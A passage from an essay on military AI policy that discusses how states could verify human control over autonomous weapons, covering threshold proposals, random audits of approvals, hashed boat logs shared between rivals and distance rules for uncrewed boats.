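Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested another kind of limit in a lecture at Tsinghua in summer 2026. Yang (2026), in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, reports that he considered a global convention unrealistic for now and proposed that countries hold off crossing critical technical thresholds defined by scientists. He wanted Washington and Beijing to take up the proposal, which would suit a danger that both already recognise. According to CNAS (2021), Chinese scholars wrote of a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning fighting too fast for people to control. But a threshold can restrain a rival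 only if outsiders can tell when it has been crossed.

### How anyone could check

Küsters and Conradie argue that closing accountability gaps requires commitments that other countries can verify. Otherwise a state that slows its own weapons can't know whether its rival has done the same.

Human control is unusually hard to verify because it isn't visible in a weapon's hardware. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that public information often doesn't show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Inspectors who saw the control room might not learn much more. Oliverio reported that the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told members of Congress in September, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Inspectors would need to know what the officer saw, how long the review took, and how often officers say no.

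Records could answer those questions, but states are reluctant to share them. Türkiye said in Geneva that nothing in the September report should require a country to share source code or training data. The United States proposed that countries voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. These exchanges would help governments understand each other's rules, but would not show whether a country's forces follow them.

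Allies could go further by letting a joint team read a random sample of one another's approvals. If officers had skipped the required review in 5 per cent of cases, a sample of 60 would include at least one of those cases about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). The team could detect a widespread problem in a day or two of reading, but it might miss a rare one, and it would depend on the host for a complete list of approvals. The United States and China would not show each other their target files on any terms.

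Rivals might accept a narrower check, made only after an incident. Every hour, the owner of an uncrewed boat would compute a digital fingerprint of the boat's log and send it to the other government. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that reveals practically nothing about the log but changes if anyone alters a single entry. If the boat later fires by mistake, the owner hands over the log for that hour, and the other government computes the fingerprint again. If the two fingerprints match, nobody has changed the log since the owner sent the first one.

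This would give the official on the hotline stronger evidence than a promise, but it would not prove that the log was accurate when it was recorded. A rival could also learn a good deal about the boat from an hour of sensor data, and the owner might decide that being believed is not worth revealing that much. The traceability clause deleted in Geneva would at least have required states to keep such records, whether or not they shared them.

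Rules about visible behaviour are much easier to check than rules about software. If two navies agree to keep armed uncrewed boats at least ten kilometres from each other's ships, both can check the distance on radar, whether a person or a machine is steering. A boat travelling at 60 kilometres an hour would take ten minutes to cover that distance, which is long enough for local commanders to call each other, though probably not for their capitals to do so. A missile fired from the boat at 900 kilometres an hour would take only 40 seconds, so the agreed distance would have to depend on the weapon, and the two navies would have to agree on what each boat carries.
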